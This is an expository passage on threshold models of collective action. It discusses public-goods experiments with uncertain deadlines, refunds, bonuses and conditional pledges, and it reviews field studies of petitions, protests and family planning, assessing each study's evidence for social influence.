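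Some groups played exactly ten rounds. In others, the game could end after any round from the eighth on, and in still others, from the sixth on. In both cases, the odds were set so that the game would last ten rounds on average. Players knew these rules.

| | Exactly ten rounds | Could end from round 8 | Could end from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 | 9 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
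| Gave less than a fair share | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Gave exactly a fair share | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| Gave more than a fair share | 38% | 44% | 50% |

(The last three rows cover members of successful groups only.)

People gave earlier when the end was uncertain. The uncertainty probably put more pressure on them than the random ending did in Munich, where a player could wait a full minute and still contribute everything with one click. Here players could give at most four units per round, so a fair share took at least five rounds. A player could safely give nothing for the first five rounds if the game was sure to last ten, but for only one round if it might stop after six. An uncertain end therefore gives players less reason to hold back, which Hilbe and colleagues' simulated players learned to do when the deadline was fixed.

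Giving earlier did not lead to more success. The target was reached by 8 of 12, 9 of 14 and 7 of 15 groups, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that these differences could easily be chance. But the uncertain deadline made the task harder. A group that gave a steady 12 units per round would reach 120 only in round ten, and the game lasted that long only 44 per cent of the time in the middle version and 41 per cent in the last. The real groups succeeded more often than that, clearly so in the middle version, so contributing early probably helped some of them reach the target before the game ended.

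Members contributed unequal amounts. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that this was because cautious players planned for a short game and bolder ones for a long game. Once the cautious players had brought a group to its target, the others had no reason to catch up. When the end of the game was uncertain, players in successful groups also tended to give more after the others had given more, which they did not do when the end was fixed. This reciprocity may have helped those groups succeed, but a group that happens to start well also gives its members more to reciprocate.

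Another remedy is to make early contributions worth more. In Wicker's experiment, 60 groups of five played nine rounds. Each player had 36 units in total and could give up to four per round. The target was 90 units, and groups that missed it faced a 70 per cent chance of losing their savings. For half the groups, each unit counted as 1.5 in the first three rounds, 1 in the next three, and 0.5 in the last three.

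These groups gave 38 units in the first three rounds and 16 in the last three, compared with 28 and 26 in groups where timing made no difference. Already in the first round, before players could react to each other, only 2 per cent of players in these groups gave nothing, compared with 9 per cent in the others. These groups reached their target 63 per cent of the time, and the others 53 per cent. With 30 groups of each kind, the experiment would usually fail to detect a real difference of that size, so we can't tell from it whether there was a real difference in success.

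Players ended up with more money when early units counted for more (14.9 units against 13.1, p = 0.02). Part of that gain comes from the rule itself, because if everyone gives the maximum for three rounds, the group reaches 90 with 12 units from each player instead of 18.

### Refunds and bonuses

A Munich player who contributes may lose the 100 tokens because the group fails, or may give them up when the group would have succeeded anyway. If the experimenters refunded contributions whenever the group fell short, only the second risk would remain.

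This changes the condition for joining. Without a refund, a contribution has to raise the chance of success by about 23 percentage points. With one, it pays if

337.5 × P₁ > 437.5 × P₀,

where P₁ is the chance of success if the player contributes and P₀ the chance if the player doesn't. The contribution now has to make success about 1.3 times as likely.

With a refund bonus, contributors to a failed project get their tokens back plus an extra payment of, say, 50 tokens. The table shows how likely the project must be to succeed, if the player contributes, for contributing to be worthwhile.

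| Chance without the player | No refund | Refund | Refund and 50-token bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | anything above 0% | always pays |
| 10% | 33% | 13% | always pays |
| 30% | 53% | 39% | always pays |
| 50% | 73% | 65% | 59% |
| 70% | 93% | 91% | 89% |

Refunds help most when success looks unlikely, as it does to someone deciding whether to contribute first. They hardly matter to players who wait because they think the group will probably reach the target without them. A refund after failure doesn't remove that incentive to free-ride.

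The bonus also removes the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If a group is heading for failure with fewer than four contributors, anyone who has kept their tokens can gain 50 by contributing. Once four have contributed, the fifth gains far more. If nobody randomizes, exactly five people contribute in every equilibrium, and the experimenters pay no bonus. But the bonus doesn't determine which five contribute, and it would make the count on the screen harder to interpret, since some early contributors might be hoping to collect 50 tokens from a failure.

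A bonus for early contributors deals with the waiting more directly. Suppose the first person to contribute receives 50 tokens whatever happens. Contributing then costs that player only 50 tokens, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 11 percentage points, rather than 23. The player would now start if they thought each of the other seven had a 30 per cent chance of following, compared with 37 per cent without the bonus. Wicker's weighting instead rewards the whole group for an early contribution, and the contributor gets no more of the reward than anyone else.

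These figures all assume that players care only about tokens and have only one chance to contribute. A player who can still contribute later will compare the bonus with what they might gain by waiting, so a small bonus may not be enough to make them contribute now.

### Conditional pledges

People would not need to wait if they could make their contributions depend directly on each other's. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, study a rule under which each person names a number, k, and promises to contribute if at least k people, including themselves, contribute.

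Suppose the Munich players send such messages, and the computer then carries out the largest set of pledges whose conditions can all be met at once. A player who names five takes no risk. Either at least four others also pay and the player ends up with 437.5 tokens, or the player pays nothing and keeps 100. Naming four would be risky, because four people might then pay for a good that needs five.

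With the pledge, no one has to contribute first. If eight players will each contribute only after four others have, the count stays at zero under the real-time protocol and each player finishes with 100 tokens. If the same eight each pledge to contribute when at least five players in total do, all their conditions are met at once and the group gets its benefit.

Conditional pledges do not settle who should pay. If all eight members pledge to contribute as long as at least five do, all eight contribute, although five would be enough. Up to three members could refuse to pledge, each keeping 100 tokens and still receiving the benefit. Refusals should stop at three, because a fourth would leave only four pledges, and then nobody would contribute or receive the benefit.

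If players revise their messages over repeated rounds, then, the group should settle on exactly five contributors. Reischmann and Oechssler prove more generally that if people choose only risk-free messages and keep switching to ones that pay them more, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The emphasis on repeated revision comes from Reischmann's *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), which argues that earlier schemes had good equilibria in theory but that less attention had gone to whether people would reach them. The binary rule has been tested in the laboratory, and Reischmann's *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015) compares conditional pledges with ordinary voluntary contributions in repeated laboratory play.

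A pledge also reveals something close to a joining threshold. Someone who names k wants k − 1 others to contribute, and the experimenter learns this even if that condition is never met. The answer doesn't depend on who clicked fastest or which counts happened to appear.

People may still have reasons to name a number other than their real threshold, depending on how the computer chooses among the pledges. If it carries out as many as it can, naming six instead of five gains a player nothing when all the others have pledged, because that player will pay anyway. But if the computer stops as soon as it has found five people whose conditions hold, a player who names six can't be one of those five. If five others have named five, this player gets the benefit without paying, so anyone who expects enough low pledges from the rest has a reason to overstate their threshold.

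Starters who go first to bring others in have a different reason to name a higher number. A pledge to contribute if at least five players do brings in the same people without the risk of going first, so a sensible starter would name five. A cautious player who has never gone first would also name five, so their pledges would be identical even though the starter's joining threshold is zero and the cautious player's is four.

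## Do thresholds explain joining outside the laboratory?

If thresholds describe real people, a researcher who can estimate them should be able to predict how far a behaviour will spread in a new place. Dozier tried this in 1977 with records from 23 Korean villages, and Granovetter described the results. The records gave the month between 1964 and 1973 when each woman first used family planning, if she ever did.

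Dozier used a regression on data from 18 of the villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, and used it to predict the thresholds of women in the other five. Dozier then put these predicted thresholds into Granovetter's equation to predict how many women would adopt. When the regression explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the adoption predictions were worse than those of an ordinary regression that ignored thresholds. When it explained more than half of the variation, they were far better, and many were close to 100 per cent accurate.

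This sharp change may occur because a regression's predictions vary less than the real values do. Suppose the thresholds in a village of 100 women follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. Nearly all the women will adopt. A regression that explains half of the variation produces predicted thresholds with a standard deviation of 10.6, which is below the critical value of about 12.2 in Granovetter's example, so the model would predict about one adopter. A regression that explains 70 per cent gives a standard deviation of about 12.5, which is above the critical value, so the model correctly predicts that nearly everyone adopts.

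Granovetter advised caution about the good results because some of the predictors could not have been measured before the period began and were too closely tied to the thresholds to really explain them. For example, if an interviewer asks a woman's opinion of family planning after she has used it for years, her answer may be a result of adopting early rather than a cause.

Even a perfect forecast would not show that the women influenced one another. Granovetter used Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They act at the same time because they all feel the rain, though a few may also be copying their neighbours. Similarly, a new clinic could have led women in a Korean village to act at the same time without influencing one another.

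### Petitions and their first day

Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, recorded the daily signature counts of 8,326 petitions to the British government between February 2009 and March 2011. Only 534 reached the 500 signatures needed for an official response, so about 94 per cent failed. (Margetts and colleagues put the figure at 95 per cent.)

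Half of the successful petitions reached 500 signatures within two days, and only 31 took more than 30 days. The number of signatures on the first day was among the best predictors of the final total. Margetts and colleagues took this as a sign that a petition needs starters.

The prediction is partly circular, because 230 of the 534 successful petitions reached 500 signatures on the day they opened, so their first-day counts already include the success they are supposed to predict. The regression also fits ordinary petitions badly. It implies that 100 extra first-day signatures go with a final total only 4 per cent higher, or about one signature for a typical petition, even though the 100 count towards that total. A few very large petitions probably determine the estimate.

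A petition could also get many signatures on its first day because its cause is popular. Suppose 10,000 people see each of two petitions on the first day and another 20,000 see each one later. One in 50 people agrees with the first petition enough to sign it, and one in 2,000 with the second, and nobody looks at the count. The first petition gets 200 signatures on its first day and 600 in all, while the second gets 5 and 15. The first-day count predicts success perfectly, even though every signer has a threshold of zero.

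Hale and colleagues offer two other explanations for why the first day mattered. The organiser's close contacts may sign at once and pass the petition on, or visitors may respond to the number of earlier signatures. The site's design may also have contributed, since visitors could sort petitions by date or by number of signatures, which made the newest and the largest easiest to find. Hale and colleagues knew of no petition that had received media coverage before it had a substantial number of signatures, but news about the issue itself could have brought many people to a petition on the same day.

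They make no causal claim and recommend experiments. For instance, a site could hide the signature count from randomly chosen visitors. If those visitors signed as often as the others, the count of early signatures would not be leading more people to sign.

### Joining Spain's protests on Twitter

In May 2011, tens of thousands of people in Spain protested against the main political parties and their handling of the financial crisis. Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011), in *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, tracked 87,569 Twitter users for a month around the first big march, on 15 May. They counted a user as having joined when that user first posted a message with one of 70 protest hashtags. The user's threshold was the share of the accounts they followed that had already joined.

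These thresholds were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, with peaks at zero and at one half. A spread like this could come from a crowd like Granovetter's, with somebody at every threshold, but it could also come from people who ignore one another or who nearly all have the same threshold. Berry and colleagues got a similar spread when they simulated people of the latter kind. If users ignore one another and post at random moments, someone who posts when 30 per cent of all users have posted will do so when about 30 per cent of their contacts have posted.

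The peak at one half may be a better sign of influence, but part of the peak could come from people with few contacts, since someone who follows two accounts can only have a measured threshold of 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

By the end of the month, 98 per cent of the users in the sample had posted about the protests, because the researchers built the sample from people who posted. It therefore can't show what share of Spanish Twitter users would have joined at each level of participation.

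Users with medium or high thresholds tended to join just after a sudden rise in the number of their contacts who were posting. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues interpret these "recruitment bursts" as evidence of influence. But the police evicted protesters on 17 May, and the authorities declared the protests illegal the next day. Either event could have prompted a user and many of their contacts to post within hours of each other.

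The researchers tried to separate the effect of news from that of contacts. The Spanish media had not covered the movement before 15 May. If coverage had then made contacts less important, more people should have joined while few of their contacts were active. The researchers found no significant shift of that kind. But this test is weak because only about 10 per cent of the users had posted by 15 May, and the number then rose quickly. Someone who joined on 20 May because of a television report would probably have had many active contacts anyway.

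Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate influence, because people tend to follow others like themselves. Posting a message is also much easier than marching, so a user's threshold for posting may be a poor predictor of their threshold for marching.

### Classmates in Chile

In *Collective action in networks*, González (2020) made a more serious attempt to separate influence from similarity. He used the daily attendance records of about 500,000 Chilean secondary-school pupils during the 2011 student protests. On 16 June, the day of a large national protest, 21 per cent of these pupils were absent, compared with an average of 7 per cent the year before. For each pupil, González identified everyone who had been in the same class since 2007, about 80 people on average.

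In a simple regression, each extra percentage point of absence among these classmates was associated with a rise of 0.49 percentage points in the pupil's own chance of being absent. Much of this association could arise because classmates share opinions, neighbourhoods and teachers. The pupil also influences these classmates, so their absence is partly a result of the pupil's own choice, a difficulty economists call the reflection problem.

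González's solution was to use classmates of classmates. Suppose Ana was once in a class with Luis, who has since moved to another school. Luis has a classmate, Rosa, who has never been in a class with Ana. If Rosa skipped school for a smaller protest on 12 May, Luis may have become more likely to skip on 16 June. González assumes that Rosa's absence in May can affect Ana's in June only through people like Luis. He then estimates the influence of classmates using only the part of their June absence that can be predicted from the May absences of students like Rosa.

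This reduced the estimate from 0.49 to 0.09, with a standard error of 0.04. Part of the fall may have occurred because the second method gives more weight to certain pupils, such as those in private schools, but most of the apparent influence seems to have come from similarity or reflection. The estimate of 0.09 may still be too high. It was 0.26 before González adjusted for earlier absences, school marks and other characteristics, which suggests that Ana resembles even the people she knows only through Luis.

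González also estimated how the effect changed with the share of classmates who were absent. It was close to zero until about half were absent and strongest at around 60 to 70 per cent, which he considers consistent with Granovetter's model. A pupil whose classmates were all absent was about 20 percentage points more likely to be absent than one with very few absent classmates. In threshold terms, classmates could change the decision of about one pupil in five, while the others would have gone to school or skipped it regardless. Granovetter wrote that his model has little interest when nearly all thresholds are at 0 or 100 per cent. About four in five of these pupils had such thresholds, which is close to that case but not quite it.

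González used attendance records, crowd estimates and a count of school uniforms in video images to calculate that about 22 per cent of the pupils who skipped school in Santiago went to the main rally, so an absent pupil was not necessarily protesting.

### When people expect a large turnout

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by changing only what people expect. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, did this with 1,234 students at a Hong Kong university before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week beforehand, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed what percentage of the other students in the study did. The true figure was 17 per cent. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students this figure.

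Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of the share of others who would march by an average of 4.5 percentage points, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by 9.5 points. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked who had gone.

| Student's first guess | Marched, among those told the true figure | Marched, among those not told |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
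| Above 17% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

(The head counts follow from the percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report.)

Students marched less when they learned that more of the others planned to go, and more when they learned that fewer did. Economists call such decisions strategic substitutes, because one person's participation takes the place of another's. Granovetter's riot model assumes the opposite, strategic complementarity, in which each person's participation encourages others.

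The researchers assigned the information at random, so friends' similarity, shared grievances and outside news cannot easily explain the differences. But only 37 of the students marched, and the effect is borderline (p < 0.1) for those who had guessed too low, though much clearer for those who had guessed too high. Students also reported their own attendance. The researchers checked whether students hid sensitive opinions and found that they spoke openly even about independence for Hong Kong, though not about political violence.

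A student who thinks the march will be large enough without them is in a similar position to a Munich player who sees that five people have already contributed. Cantoni and colleagues suggest two further reasons for staying away when a large march is expected. Students thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a government crackdown, and going to a small march may show more commitment. The researchers expect complementarity to be more common in a single uprising that will either remove a dictator or be crushed, whereas the Hong Kong march took place every year and the government usually tolerated it.

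In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) found the same pattern among 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before the climate strike of September 2019. They gave randomly chosen participants information that changed how many others they expected to attend. On average, expecting turnout among the study's participants to be one percentage point higher reduced a person's chance of attending by 0.67 percentage points. This is a large effect, given that only 11 per cent attended. Before receiving any information, participants guessed 25 per cent on average, so many may have stayed at home because they overestimated how many others would go.

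A survey that did not randomly assign information could easily have shown the opposite. Someone with many activist friends is likely both to expect a large crowd and to join it, so expectations and attendance would rise together even if expecting a larger crowd made each person less willing to go.

The direction of the effect varies between groups. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) ran two field experiments and showed supporters of a right-leaning and a left-leaning movement low or high official estimates of turnout. Right-leaning supporters became less willing to attend when they expected their own side's protest to be larger, while left-leaning supporters became more willing. The size of the opposing protest made no difference. Hager and colleagues think social motives are stronger on the left, where people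 may enjoy protesting together. However, they measured intentions, which people do not always act on. In Hong Kong, 17 per cent planned to march and about 3 per cent did.

The same team found free-riding in actual behaviour among people already active in politics. In *Political Activists as Freeriders*, they worked with a major European party during a national election and told randomly chosen canvassers how many fellow canvassers intended to take part. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought canvassed less.

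These people have an upper threshold. We can't tell from their responses whether they also have a lower one, because the experiments changed the final turnout they expected, not the number who had already joined. Someone who stays at home because they expect a big march might still wait for a few others before joining a small one.

### How real protests and petitions differ from the game

The Munich players knew exactly how many contributors they needed, but people deciding whether to join a march do not. In 2003, about half a million people marched in Hong Kong and the government withdrew a security bill, but nobody could have said beforehand whether 300,000 would have been enough. Without a known target, people can't tell when their participation would be pivotal or when it is no longer needed.

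Petitions are closer to the game, and people seem to respond to their targets. On the old British site, unusually few petitions grew far beyond 500 signatures. The site that replaced it in 2011 eventually promised a response at 10,000 signatures, although *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) reports that the number was unclear at first. The new site also set a threshold of 100,000 for a parliamentary debate, and *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013) reports that petitions rarely grew much after passing it.

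*What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) examines 10,950 petitions from 2015 to 2017. The distribution of their signatures follows a smooth curve up to 10,000, with no break at the old target of 500, but departs from it at 10,000 and 100,000. The break moved when the target did, so it is unlikely to reflect only how many people care about each issue. Organisers may stop campaigning once they reach a target, or potential signers may think the petition no longer needs them. But some people keep signing long after a target has been met. A petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union reached 4.15 million signatures.

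Outside the laboratory, people also risk different amounts by joining. Every Munich contributor gave up 100 tokens, but Granovetter expected teachers without tenure, who have more to lose, to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. In Chile, González estimates that skipping school on 16 June made a pupil a third more likely to have to repeat the year. A pupil with excellent marks could take that risk more easily than one who was close to failing. Early joiners may therefore be the people with the least to lose, rather than the most committed or the most generous.

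People often can't see how many others have joined. Granovetter pointed out that women who use family planning may keep it private for fear of being among the few who do. Many other women may then hold back because they don't know that enough women have joined to meet their thresholds. Sociologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Privately correcting people's beliefs about what most others support may not be enough, because each person may still think that everyone else is mistaken. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, tested this possibility in a field experiment with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan. They studied whether information about support for women's political activism has a different effect when women know that others have received it too.

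Finally, Munich players were anonymous, while many protesters go with people they know. This may help explain why pupils in Chile were more likely to skip school when their classmates did, while students in Hong Kong were less likely to march when they expected more of the other participants to go. A pupil who stays away from a protest that all their friends attend misses a shared experience and may face their disapproval, whereas someone who stays away from a march of strangers faces neither, and the march goes ahead without them. González found stronger effects in smaller groups of classmates and no sign that mobile internet coverage mattered, so he favoured social pressure over the spread of information as the explanation. The same person could therefore have a minimum threshold for friends and a maximum for the crowd, joining only if at least three friends are going but staying at home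 if the march already looks big enough. An experimenter could test this by telling some people about their friends' plans and others about strangers' plans before the same march.
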